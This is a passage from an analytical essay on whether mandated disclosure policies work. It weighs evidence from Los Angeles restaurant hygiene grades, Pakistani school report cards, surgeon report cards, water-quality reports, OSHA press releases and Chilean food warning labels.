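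On mortgages, Winston notes that the gap in home ownership between white and minority families narrowed by only 2 percentage points between 1989 and 1998. In 1998, nearly 70 percent of white families owned their homes, compared with less than 45 percent of minority families. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most families do not buy a house in any given year, so even a large change in new lending would affect overall ownership slowly. His stronger argument is that the law's data did not include applicants' credit histories or debts, so they could not show whether a bank had rejected someone because of race. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had to collect much more detailed information to establish that lenders treated minority applicants worse than similar white ones.

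Winston's policy advice goes further than his evidence. Weak evidence that a law worked doesn't show that it failed, and he himself calls for more research. He also expects firms' concern for their reputations and the threat of lawsuits to solve many information problems, but both work better when people can find out what a firm has done.

He does allow that a mandate might help where most firms would like to publish information but none dares to go first. For example, a fast-food chain that advertised its clean kitchens might frighten customers away from fast food altogether and provoke its competitors. He therefore takes restaurant grades more seriously than the other regimes, though he suspects they got credit for a nationwide decline in food poisoning.

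## How strong is the evidence from restaurant hygiene grades?

If Winston's suspicion is right, Fung and colleagues lose their best example. They rate the Los Angeles grades "highly effective", and much of the evidence for that comes from a single study. The economists Jin and Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that diners began to favor cleaner restaurants, inspection scores rose, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. The first two findings still look fairly good, but the fall in admissions probably has another explanation.

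### What Jin and Leslie compared

The first cards appeared only two months after the television broadcast about filthy kitchens, so restaurants had little time to prepare. Jin and Leslie collected the results of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, the quarterly revenue of individual restaurants from confidential tax records, and hospital admissions for digestive disorders across California from 1995 to 1999. They had usable inspection and revenue records for 13,544 restaurants.

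Displaying the card became compulsory at different times in different places. From January 16, 1998, inspectors gave a card to every restaurant they visited, but each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether restaurants had to put it in the window. By the end of that year, 80 percent of the restaurants in the sample were in places that required it. Elsewhere, a restaurant with a C did not have to display it.

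### Diners reacted

Before restaurants had to display grade cards, their revenue did not change when their hygiene scores did, presumably because customers did not know the scores. After display became compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7 percent at restaurants with a B and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. Owners therefore had more to gain from an A than to lose from a C, at least compared with their earlier sales.

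The evidence from restaurant hygiene grades is good because it records what people spent. Jin and Leslie could also compare restaurants that had a grade card with others that were still waiting for an inspector, and the timing of inspections was random.

A later paper, *Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2020), also found that consumers responded to hygiene scores posted online. CityHealth, which rates the policies of large American cities, cites a New York City study in which at least 76 percent of diners said they had considered the grade when choosing where to eat. Diners may exaggerate this in a survey, so the tax records are stronger evidence.

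The results were weaker where display was optional. Restaurants with an A earned 3.3 percent more than before, but Jin and Leslie could not detect any difference between them and restaurants with a B or C. They suggest that customers who saw no card assumed the inspector had not come yet.

### Scores rose, but inspectors awarded them

The average inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90 between 1996 and 1998, but much of the increase came from changes to the inspection test rather than cleaner kitchens. In July 1997, the county stopped letting inspectors deduct up to 40 points for their overall impression of a restaurant, and scores rose by about 8 points. It revised the test again in March 1998, two months after the first grade cards appeared. After allowing for both revisions, Jin and Leslie attribute an increase of 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, to compulsory display of the cards.

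Even that figure is less certain than the revenue results. Every restaurant inspected after January 16 received a card, so the estimate depends mainly on comparing scores before and after that date, with no ungraded group inspected over the same period. Inspectors also seem to have become stricter after the November 1997 broadcast. If so, scores were unusually low just before the cards were introduced, which would make the later rise look larger.

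Inspectors seem to have become more lenient after the grade cards were introduced. Before the cards, scores formed a smooth curve. Afterwards, there was a large spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A, and a smaller one at 80. Jin and Leslie think it much more likely that inspectors ignored a violation to spare a restaurant a B than that owners did just enough cleaning to get the grade they wanted. Inspectors deducted 2 points for a dirty toilet, so overlooking one would turn an 88 into a 90. This has the same result as gaming, except that the inspector raises the score and the owner need not do anything.

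Jin and Leslie have one good piece of evidence that restaurants really changed. They looked separately at faults in the building, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls. An inspector can't easily ignore these faults because a colleague may notice them at the next visit, and an owner can't install ventilation just for the day of the inspection. Deductions for these faults fell by the equivalent of 19 percent. However, walls and ventilation probably matter less for food poisoning than how staff handle raw chicken.

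Scores also rose by 3.25 points where display was optional, about three-quarters as much as where it was compulsory. The action cycle does not easily explain this rise, since diners in those places did not noticeably punish restaurants for a B. Owners may have improved in advance because they expected their city to make display compulsory soon, as most cities did. But lenient inspectors would have produced the same pattern, because inspectors issued grade cards in both places.

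### The fall in hospital admissions

Jin and Leslie checked whether food had become safer by using hospital admissions, which do not depend on how generously inspectors grade. In 1998, admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. Admissions in Los Angeles for other digestive disorders rose by 2.9 percent, which suggested that the fall was specific to foodborne illness. A statistical model using both comparisons produced the estimate of 20 percent.

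Admissions could have fallen without restaurants improving if diners had moved from dirty restaurants to clean ones. Jin and Leslie therefore combined the admissions data with data on spending at restaurants with high, middling and low scores. They concluded that restaurants had become safer, and that meals at home had become safer by about the same amount. They attributed the improvement at home to supermarkets also receiving grades. In hindsight, similar improvements in both places would also be expected if something had made the whole food supply safer.

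### The egg outbreak

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began. They came across the outbreak while planning a trial of restaurant grades in the Seattle area. They had assumed that the 20 percent figure was correct and wanted to know why such an effect would be so much harder to detect there.

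The hospital records cover 1983 to 2009, and the reports of foodborne illness cover 1990 to 2015. The reports are useful because most people with food poisoning never go to the hospital. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, compared with 1,701 laboratory-confirmed cases.

The outbreak seems to have come mainly from a single large egg ranch. Five southern counties warned the public about raw eggs, and egg producers introduced salmonella testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures. Cases then fell for several years. Northern California had no overall increase during the outbreak, so it had no similar decline afterwards.

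The rest of California is a misleading control group for Los Angeles. The comparison works only if both would have followed the same trend without the grade cards, but Los Angeles was recovering from an outbreak that much of the state had escaped. Jin and Leslie's data don't include the outbreak's peak because they begin in 1995.

Neighboring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, is a more suitable comparison. Ho and colleagues give these numbers of reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people:

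| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the first year of the cards, cases fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles and by about 41 percent in Orange County.

Ho and colleagues then reran the original model as if the other southern counties, rather than Los Angeles, had introduced the cards. None of those counties changed its grading policy in those years, so the model should have shown no effect. It showed a fall of about a quarter, almost the same as for Los Angeles.

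The model also wrongly assumed that, outside Los Angeles, admissions for foodborne illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend. After grading began, admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 17 percent in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, while those for other digestive disorders rose by 8 or 9 percent. There was therefore almost no difference between the two areas that the cards could have caused. But because the original model averages the two trends in the control counties, it misses most of their fall in foodborne illness. Using it to compare Los Angeles with its neighbors produces an estimate that the cards reduced these admissions by about 24 percent.

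These are the main estimates by Ho and colleagues for compulsory display from 1995 to 1999, converted to percentages, with approximate 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Control group | Change in admissions | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rest of California | −27% | −36% to −16% |
| Corrected | Rest of California | −18% | −30% to −4% |
| Corrected, with campylobacter | Rest of California | −10% | −23% to +6% |
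| Corrected | Rest of Southern California | 0% | −18% to +22% |

The first estimate is a little larger than Jin and Leslie's because of small differences in the data. The original study left out Campylobacter, a common bacterium. Including it makes the total less sensitive to the salmonella outbreak.

Correcting the model alone does not remove the effect, as the second row shows. The effect disappears when the control group consists of counties that went through the same outbreak. Even then, the range is wide enough to include a 10 percent fall, so the reanalysis removes the evidence for a large benefit but does not prove that the cards had none.

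Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, and say they have no evidence against them.

### Could the cards have protected the neighbors?

Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain in their reply, also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to the rest of the state. They find that the fall is pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest this may be because the cards also improved hygiene in neighboring counties. For example, a restaurant chain might apply its new cleaning rules to all its branches in the region.

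In their response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) quote Jin and Leslie as accepting that the corrected model is "more trustworthy". The two sides also agree that Los Angeles and its neighbors had similar trends, but disagree about why.

Handan-Nader and Ho have the better case. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about 120 miles from Los Angeles. If the benefits had spread from Los Angeles, they should have appeared there before reaching other counties, but in the original model the effect is equally large throughout the region in the first quarter of 1998. By Jin and Leslie's own count, restaurants in Los Angeles County had no card yet for roughly 85 percent of that quarter. The decline had also begun in 1994, more than three years before the broadcast that led to the cards.

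The timing also explains why the comparison with northern California still shows a fall. When Handan-Nader and Ho added data from 1993 and 1994, they found that Los Angeles and the north had followed different trends before the cards, so the north can't be used to estimate what would have happened without them. Spillovers would not support the original study's finding either, because its control group included the neighboring counties. If the cards had helped those counties too, the comparison would have understated the cards' benefits.

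The two sides also disagree about campylobacter. Jin and Leslie cite research to argue that it rarely causes outbreaks in restaurants. Handan-Nader and Ho reply that restaurants were the most common identified source of hospital admissions from campylobacter outbreaks between 1998 and 2017, at 19 percent. The choice of control group matters more, because the effect disappears when the rest of Southern California is the control, whether or not campylobacter cases are included.

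The effect of the cards would be hard to isolate even without the outbreak. Jin and Leslie acknowledge that media attention, political pressure and educational efforts could also have affected hygiene in Los Angeles. On the present evidence, the cards changed where people ate and probably improved some kitchens, but nobody has shown that they reduced food poisoning, which was the county's purpose. Fung and colleagues call a disclosure policy effective only if it advances its purpose, and the cards may not meet that standard.

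### Grades in other cities

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the original study came out. In 61 percent of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified, officials or commentators cited the study's finding on illness. CityHealth still tells cities that the Los Angeles grades were associated with a 13.1 percent decrease in hospital admissions. That figure apparently comes from a 2005 version of the analysis, in which Ho and colleagues found the same problems.

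Evidence from other cities also casts doubt on the grades themselves. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, focusing on San Diego and New York. Grade inflation in San Diego was so severe that nearly every restaurant had an A. Diners there learned very little from the card, and owners with an A had little reason to improve.

Ho found that New York, which introduced letter grades in July 2010, inspected restaurants inconsistently, and that a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later. This means owners can't rely on a cleaner kitchen to earn them a better grade, and choosing a restaurant with an A may not get diners a cleaner meal. Ho also found no discernible reduction in foodborne illness. Inspectors had to spend time resolving disputes over grades, which took them away from more serious hazards. Disclosure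 could therefore make food less safe even if diners pay attention to it.

Some evidence does favor grading. Food Safety Magazine reports a survey in which agencies that graded inspections had 61 percent fewer outbreaks on average, and 25 percent fewer salmonella cases, than agencies that did not. But agencies that choose to grade may also have more money, better inspectors or fewer restaurants to cover, so the survey can't show that grading caused the difference.

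The trial in the Seattle area avoids this problem because Handan-Nader, Ho and the local health department introduced grading in different places at different times, in random order. An outbreak would therefore be about as likely to strike places with grades as places without them. The trial had an 85 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in reported illness, and it found no evidence of any health benefit. It could have missed a smaller benefit, and critics of the Los Angeles study ran the trial. Even so, it is a much better test than comparing Los Angeles with counties that never had the outbreak.

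## Is it users' reactions that make disclosers change?

Diners in Los Angeles reacted to the grade cards and some kitchens probably improved, but the diners did not necessarily cause the improvement. An owner might clean a kitchen because customers are leaving or complaining, because a bad grade is embarrassing, or because the inspector found a problem nobody had noticed. Researchers can sometimes tell these causes apart by studying places where one of them is missing, such as a town whose residents cannot change their water supplier.

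### Parents who stayed and spoke up

The best evidence that users can change disclosers' behavior comes from an experiment with school report cards in rural Pakistan. In *Report Cards*, Andrabi, Das and Khwaja (2017) studied 112 villages in Punjab province that each had at least one private school. The villages had seven schools on average. Children rarely attend school outside their village, so each village is a separate market. In 2004 the researchers tested about 12,000 third-graders in English, mathematics and Urdu. They then chose half the villages at random to receive report cards.

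One page of each card gave the child's own scores, and the other gave the average score of every school in the village. The researchers handed the cards to parents and schools at meetings in September, where they explained the figures but did not recommend what to do. They also announced that they would repeat the exercise a year later. Most children who change schools do so in April, so the schools had about six months to respond before parents were likely to move their children.

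A year later, test scores in the villages with report cards were 0.11 standard deviations higher than in the other villages, and children there had learned about 42 percent more over the year. Private schools there charged 17 percent less, and the share of primary-age children in school rose by about 3 percentage points. The exercise cost about $1 per child.

The effects varied considerably by type of school. "High-scoring" here means above the 60th percentile in the original tests.

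| Effect of report cards | Low-scoring private schools | High-scoring private schools | Government schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, in standard deviations | +0.31 | No clear change | +0.09 |
| Annual fee, in rupees | No clear change | −337 | No fees |
| Chance of closing | +12.5 percentage points | No clear change | Rarely close |
| Parents' contact with teachers, in standard deviations | +0.38 | No clear change | +0.14 |

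Very few parents moved their children. The rate of switching was not noticeably higher in villages with report cards, and children who stayed at the same school gained as much as the average child. The improvement therefore came from the schools, not from parents picking better ones. Parents did not spend more time or money on their children's education either. But low-scoring private schools seem to have cut breaks by about 12 minutes a day to make more time for teaching.

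The threat of losing pupils may still have mattered. In the villages with report cards, about six more low-scoring private schools closed than would have otherwise, and their rivals must have noticed. Low-scoring private schools also improved by 0.40 standard deviations in villages with stronger competition and by 0.15 elsewhere, though the difference could be due to chance. The threat can work without any pupils leaving if a private school improves quickly enough to keep them.

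Government schools are more revealing because they faced much less market pressure. They charge no fees, rarely close, and leave most decisions about staff and pay to the province. Their improvement did not depend on competition. But parents had more contact with teachers after the report cards arrived. Before the experiment, a third of parents had never met their child's teacher and nearly half did not know the teacher's name. Andrabi and colleagues think that parents who could point to a bad result put pressure on teachers and principals, who then worked harder.

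This is plausible, but the survey asked whether parents had met the teacher, could recall the teacher's name and had a view of the teacher's involvement. It did not record complaints. A teacher who decided to try harder might also have made more effort to meet parents, so the contact could be a result of the improvement as well as a cause.

The schools also received report cards, and some may have improved simply because they learned how they compared with others. The changes in fees help test this explanation. In Andrabi and colleagues' model, parents treat a high fee as a sign of a good school, and good schools must charge enough to make the sign believable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good teaching costs 800 rupees per child, poor teaching costs 500, and half the parents would notice poor teaching and leave. A school that charges a high fee for poor teaching saves 300 rupees on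 each child who stays but loses the margin it would have earned on each child who leaves. Honest schools therefore need a margin of at least 300 rupees, and so a fee of at least 1,100. If report cards raise the share of parents who notice to three-quarters, a fee of 900 is enough.

High-scoring private schools cut their fees, although their test scores had not changed. It is hard to see why they would have done this merely because they had learned more about themselves. Fees are weaker evidence of what motivated the low-scoring private schools, which made the largest gains. A head teacher who discovers that her school is the worst in the village might want to improve it whatever the parents do. Andrabi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine conclusively which part of the report card mattered most.

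The comparison between schools was probably important. The study contrasts its results with those of an experiment in India that told parents how children performed in the village as a whole but gave no scores for individual schools. That information had no effect on its own. A parent who knows only that the village's children read badly has no particular reason to blame the local head teacher.

The experiment also had advantages that an ordinary disclosure law lacks, because the researchers ran the tests themselves and explained the results to parents in person. They measured success with the same kind of test reported on the cards, so they can't say whether schools neglected other things that matter to children. The gains were still there after two years, but by then the villages had received a second set of cards, so it is unclear how long the effect of one card would have lasted.

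### Surgeons and professional pride

Patients had much less influence over American heart surgeons than parents seem to have had over Pakistani schools. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked artery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both in November of that year. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. In 2007, Fung and colleagues rated such reporting ineffective, but at least some surgeons seem to have responded to it.

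In *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, a 2013 paper, the economist Jonathan Kolstad tried to find out why surgeons in Pennsylvania responded to report cards. If surgeons care only about profit, a report card should affect them only by changing how many patients they attract. But surgeons may also want to be good at their job. The report cards showed how their results compared with those of colleagues after adjusting for differences in their patients. Surgeons could not easily learn this on their own, so one who had thought she was above average might discover that she was not.

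Kolstad estimated that surgeons' response to information that was new to them but unrelated to patient demand was four times as large as their response to profit incentives. Of these studies, his most directly challenges the action cycle, because it suggests that disclosers can react strongly to the information itself.

The report cards were public, so apart from pride, a surgeon with a poor result might have worried about what colleagues, hospital managers or referring doctors would think, even if patient demand was unaffected. If colleagues count as users, some of what Kolstad calls intrinsic motivation may be a response to users. His result is fairly good evidence that losing patients was not the main reason surgeons changed, but weaker evidence that they would have responded the same way if their results had been sent to them privately.

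Surgeons can also get better scores by avoiding very sick patients. Deaths after bypass surgery could then fall even though surgeons had become no better at it. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) examined whether report cards in New York and Pennsylvania led doctors and hospitals to avoid such patients. Several earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements, but they looked only at patients who had the operation, so they could not detect any harm to patients who no longer got it.

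Adjusting the figures for illness does not remove the temptation to avoid sicker patients. The state might record that two patients both have diabetes, while their surgeon can see that one has a much more severe case. Operating on that patient tends to hurt the surgeon's score. A less skilled surgeon has a further reason to prefer healthy patients, because almost any surgeon gets good results with them and differences in skill are harder to see. A surgeon who performs few operations also has to worry about bad luck, since two or three unexpected deaths can put him at the bottom of a public ranking, and a run of good luck is unlikely to help his reputation as much.

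To get around the problem, Dranove and colleagues studied elderly Americans who had suffered a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals can't easily choose which of these patients arrive. The researchers used records from 1987 to 1994 for about 1.8 million people covered by Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states, and judged how ill patients had been by their hospital costs and days in hospital in the year before the heart attack.

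After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than the trend elsewhere would have predicted. The measured severity of their earlier illness fell by about 4 to 5 percent. Heart attack patients as a whole had not become healthier, so the change was in which patients got surgery. Heart attack patients became slightly more likely to have a bypass within a year, with the entire increase among those who had not been hospitalized in the year before their heart attack.

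Sicker patients ended up worse off. They were no more likely to have a bypass and less likely to have angioplasty, an alternative that widens the artery with a small balloon. Compared with healthier patients, their rate of returning to the hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. Their rate of returning with another heart attack rose by about half a point, from 5.5 percent. Under one assumption about when the New York report cards took effect, the death rate among sicker patients rose by 0.8 percentage points, but under the other it did not change significantly.

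Healthier patients did slightly better because of the report cards, and severely ill heart attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues use as a rough indicator of quality. This suggests that patients or their doctors made some use of the information. But spending also rose, and the researchers conclude that the report cards left patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

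The study measured the mix of patients in each hospital, so it did not observe surgeons turning patients away. But in a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. The statistical result also depends on the assumption that nothing else changed in New York and Pennsylvania at the same time. When the researchers used only three nearby states for comparison, the increase in spending was no longer clear, but sicker patients still fared worse.

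Kolstad's findings, which suggest better surgery, are compatible with those of Dranove and colleagues, which suggest worse care. A surgeon who wants to do good work will try to find out why patients are dying, while one who mainly wants to look good can refuse the next difficult case. Both respond to the report card even if no patients leave for another surgeon, so concern about reputation can change behavior a great deal without making the policy effective.

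### Does the report have to be public?

If disclosers improve just because they learn how well they perform, governments could send them the results privately instead of publishing them. Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler tested this in Wisconsin in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003). They compared hospitals whose results appeared in a public report with hospitals that received a private report and hospitals that received no report.

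Hospitals in the public report made more effort to improve than those given a private report, especially in areas where they had scored badly. Managers also learn about their hospital's weaknesses from a private report, so the difference suggests that publicity had its own effect. The threat of losing patients may not explain that effect. In a 2005 follow-up, the same researchers found that care had improved in the clinical area covered by the public report, but that hospitals with bad scores had not lost market share. Their surveys did suggest that the report had affected local people's opinions of the hospitals, and managers had expected it to affect their hospitals' public image.

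The hospitals in the public report were all in one part of the state, where employers had organized the report, and they may have differed from hospitals elsewhere. The researchers randomly assigned the remaining hospitals to receive a private report or no report, so the comparison between those two groups is more reliable than the one between public and private reports.

The Wisconsin results seem to conflict with Kolstad's, since pride should also motivate improvement when results are private. Pride may have a stronger effect on individuals. A surgeon's death rate reflects her own skill, while a hospital's score describes an organization, and a manager who receives it privately can ignore it. Alternatively, Kolstad may have partly measured concern about professional reputation, which also depends on other people seeing the results.

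### Customers who cannot leave

Water companies are a useful test because most households can buy from only one. A 1996 law made American water systems report contaminants to their customers. It required large systems to mail the reports to every customer, but often let smaller ones use cheaper methods, such as printing them in a newspaper.

Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used this difference in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). They examined 517 Massachusetts water systems between 1990 and 2003 and found that requiring systems to mail reports reduced violations of drinking-water rules by 30 to 44 percent. The more serious violations, which concern health, fell by 40 to 57 percent.

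Customers could not have caused this by switching to another supplier. The utilities are also unlikely to have learned much about their own water, because they already had to test it and report violations to regulators. But now every customer would receive a notice of any violation in the mail. Customers could then complain or pressure local politicians, which managers may have wanted to avoid.

The reports did little to help people decide whether to drink the water, since the figures could be a year old. But last year's violation may still embarrass a manager. Information can therefore influence the discloser even when it is badly suited to users' decisions.

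Large utilities have more staff and money than small ones, so they might have reduced violations faster anyway as federal standards changed. Utilities can also manipulate the number of violations. In a later study with Katrina Jessoe, Bennear and Olmstead found that some Massachusetts systems took extra water samples to avoid breaking the rule on bacteria, which limits the share of samples that may test positive. An extra clean sample lowers that share without making the water safer. It is not clear how much of the improvement after 1996 came from this kind of manipulation.

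### Making an example of one employer

Disclosure may also influence companies that have nothing to disclose yet. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace-safety law, began issuing press releases about employers that had received large penalties. It generally did so only if the penalty exceeded a certain amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied the effects of this publicity by comparing cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it, where the violations were about as serious but OSHA generally issued no press release.

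After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, others nearby in the same industry complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does.

These employers were reacting to bad publicity about another employer. No customer had seen anything bad about them and no worker had left because of it, so they must have been responding to what they thought might happen. This is strong evidence that companies can act in anticipation, as Fung and colleagues claim.

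It is less clear whether the employers feared publicity or enforcement. Managers who read a press release learn that their factory might appear in the newspaper, but they are also reminded that OSHA inspects factories like theirs and imposes heavy fines. Comparing similar penalties on either side of the cutoff does not separate these two fears, because nearby employers are less likely to hear about an unpublicized penalty. The press releases also differ from targeted transparency because they described only a few offenders after an inspection. Johnson's result is therefore better evidence about the fear of exposure than about routine reports, which may attract no attention.

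### The telltale heart

Disclosers may overestimate how many people are paying attention. In *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything*, a 2014 review, George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman call this the "telltale heart" effect. In Edgar Allan Poe's story, a murderer hides his victim under the floorboards and confesses because he is convinced that the police, who have noticed nothing, can hear the heart beating. Similarly, a manager who knows what is wrong with a product may assume that the public will notice it in a disclosure that hardly anyone reads.

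The effect would explain how a disclosure can change the company that writes it even when it doesn't help readers. It also fits evidence from psychology that students who wear an embarrassing T-shirt into a room overestimate how many people notice it.

The studies of water systems and workplaces do not show that managers overestimated how many people would read their reports. To show that, researchers would have to ask managers how many readers they expected and compare the answers with the actual number. A manager can also have good reason to worry about a report that few people read. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a journalist will find a bad figure and cause a scandal that costs the company $1 million. The company should be willing to spend up to $20,000 a year to prevent this, even though in most years nobody will look.

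It matters whether managers overestimate users' reactions or realistically fear a rare scandal, because a mistake should fade with experience. If managers improve their water because they expect thousands of angry calls, and only three people call, they will probably worry less the following year. A realistic fear of scandal has no such reason to fade, and it might even grow when a scandal hits another company, as the response to OSHA's press releases suggests.

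None of these studies followed disclosers long enough, or measured their beliefs closely enough, to show whether the effect lasts. The Massachusetts data end only a few years after the first reports went out. The Wisconsin follow-up came about two years after the public report, and local people had noticed the report.

Disclosers who improve because they overestimate their audience may keep some of the improvements after they learn the truth. A utility that has bought a new filter is unlikely to remove it after discovering that customers throw the report away. Improvements that depend on continued effort, such as careful cleaning or regular safety checks, are more likely to lapse. A policy that relies on this mistake is therefore likely to work best at the start and on problems that a company has to fix only once.

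### Should disclosure be judged by its readers?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the broadest case against disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, a 2011 article that they later expanded into a book. They argue that it requires too much of people. To benefit from a loan document or a medical consent form, someone must notice, read and understand it, then use it to make a better decision. Most people do not want to work that hard, and those who do soon run out of time, because each new disclosure takes time away from the others. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure looks helpful and costs the government little.

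Richard Craswell replied in 2013 that this overlooks disclosure's effect on sellers. His article *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* distinguishes static disclosure, which helps consumers choose among the products already on sale, from dynamic disclosure, which gives sellers a reason to offer better products. A nutrition label might do little for a shopper comparing two salad dressings but lead a manufacturer to make a healthier one. A study that measures only how shoppers choose would miss the change in the product.

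Craswell says he agrees with roughly 85 percent of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue, including that lawmakers use disclosure too often, understand its pitfalls poorly and sometimes treat it as a convenient excuse. But he objects to the claim that disclosure almost never works. He also warns that improvements by sellers are difficult to measure, because a researcher has to rule out other causes and then isolate the effect of the legal requirement. The disputed fall in food poisoning in Los Angeles illustrates this difficulty.

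The evidence supports Craswell on the main point. Massachusetts water systems seem to have improved even though their reports were of little use to customers, and Pakistani schools improved although few parents moved their children. Neither result would be expected from Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence that people ignore disclosures.

However, his reply does not justify most of the documents they criticize. A water report can reveal that a utility broke the law, but a long loan agreement or privacy policy usually contains nothing that would embarrass the company, and often no figure to compare with a competitor's. If nobody reads such a document, and the company has no reason to mind if people do, it is unlikely to change the behavior of readers or the company. The strongest results in these studies involve a score, a death rate, a violation or a penalty, each of which identifies who did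 badly.

Disclosure that changes disclosers' behavior can also do harm that Craswell's distinction does not capture. Report cards on bypass surgery gave surgeons a stronger incentive to get good results, and some responded by avoiding patients who needed help. Disclosure has to strengthen sellers' incentives and also make sure they reward the right behavior.

### Which links in the cycle are necessary?

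A change in what users buy is the least necessary link in the action cycle. Hospitals in Wisconsin improved without losing market share, and water suppliers improved even though their customers could not switch. Users do not always have to read the information either, as long as disclosers believe someone might. But a company that publishes reports for years without consequences has little reason to keep worrying about who reads them.

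It is harder to show that disclosers would change with no audience at all. Kolstad's study of surgeons comes closest to showing that disclosers will improve simply because they have learned something about themselves, but the surgeons' colleagues could read the report cards too. In Wisconsin, public reports prompted more effort than private ones. Fung and colleagues are therefore probably wrong if they mean that information must become a routine part of users' decisions. The weaker claim, that disclosers must expect some kind of reaction, has held up fairly well, partly because it is so broad that almost any improvement could be explained by a manager's worry about how someone would react.

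There is no obvious substitute for the discloser's part in the cycle. In every case where disclosure worked, the people in charge cared about something the information could affect, such as pupils, reputation or pride in their work, and they were able to act on it. Disclosure also works only if improving the practice is more attractive than improving the reported figure. A school with low scores could spend more of the day teaching, but a surgeon with a high death rate could improve the figure by declining to operate.

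## Does the form of the disclosure matter?

How easily a discloser can look better without improving depends partly on what the law requires it to publish. A regulator can require a warning on any product that crosses a limit, as Chile does for unhealthy food; a number that every discloser calculates in the same way, as the UK does for the gender pay gap; or a statement in the discloser's own words, as the UK does for forced labor.

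### Warnings on Chilean food

Since June 2016, packaged food in Chile has had to carry a warning on the front, such as "High in sugar", if it exceeds a limit for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams.

These labels are closer to warnings than to targeted transparency, because the government has already decided how much sugar is too much. A shopper can't tell from the label whether the cereal contains 23 grams of sugar or 45, though the exact figures remain in a table on the back, much as on American food. Chilean legislators added the warnings because they thought the table was too complicated for shoppers to use.

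Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied breakfast cereal using purchases at Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer, from 2015 to 2018. After the law took effect, sales of cereals with a warning fell by 26.4 percent relative to sales of cereals without one. A shopper who switched from a cereal with a warning to one without counts twice in this figure, as a loss to the first group and a gain to the second.

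The warnings had the most effect when they surprised people. The researchers asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which then had no such labels, to estimate the calories in each cereal. Cereals that people wrongly thought were low in calories lost about 40 percent of their sales relative to unlabeled ones, and the loss lasted. Cereals that people already knew were high in calories also lost sales at first, but that effect faded after six months.

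Manufacturers changed their recipes too:

| | Calories | Sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per 100 grams | 350 kcal | 22.5 g |
| Cereals above the limit in 2016 | 55 | 27 |
| Of those, below it by 2018 | 13 | 9 |
| Of those, only just below it | 8 | 6 |
| Average per 100 grams in 2016 | 383.6 kcal | 21.54 g |
| Average per 100 grams in 2018 | 372.8 kcal | 19.06 g |

The clustering just below the limits is unusually good evidence that manufacturers were trying to avoid the warning. A company following a general trend toward healthier food would have no particular reason to stop at 22 grams. But lost sales were not the only reason to avoid a warning, because the same law banned companies from selling labeled food in schools and from advertising it to children under 14. The researchers had nutritional data only from early 2016 and from 2018, so they can't tell whether manufacturers waited for sales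 to fall before changing their products.

A single limit also gives manufacturers no reason to cut sugar from 45 grams to 30, or from 22 to 10. Much therefore depends on where the government sets it. In Barahona and colleagues' model of the cereal market, the limit that benefits consumers most is lower than the one that informs them most, because a lower limit pushes manufacturers to improve more products. Choosing the lower limit would reduce sugar intake by an additional 38 percent.

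According to the same model, the policy benefited consumers about 70 percent more than it would have if shoppers had responded but manufacturers had not. This supports Craswell's point that a study of shoppers alone can miss much of what disclosure does. But the model assumes that the new recipes taste the same as the old ones, which makes the changes look more attractive.

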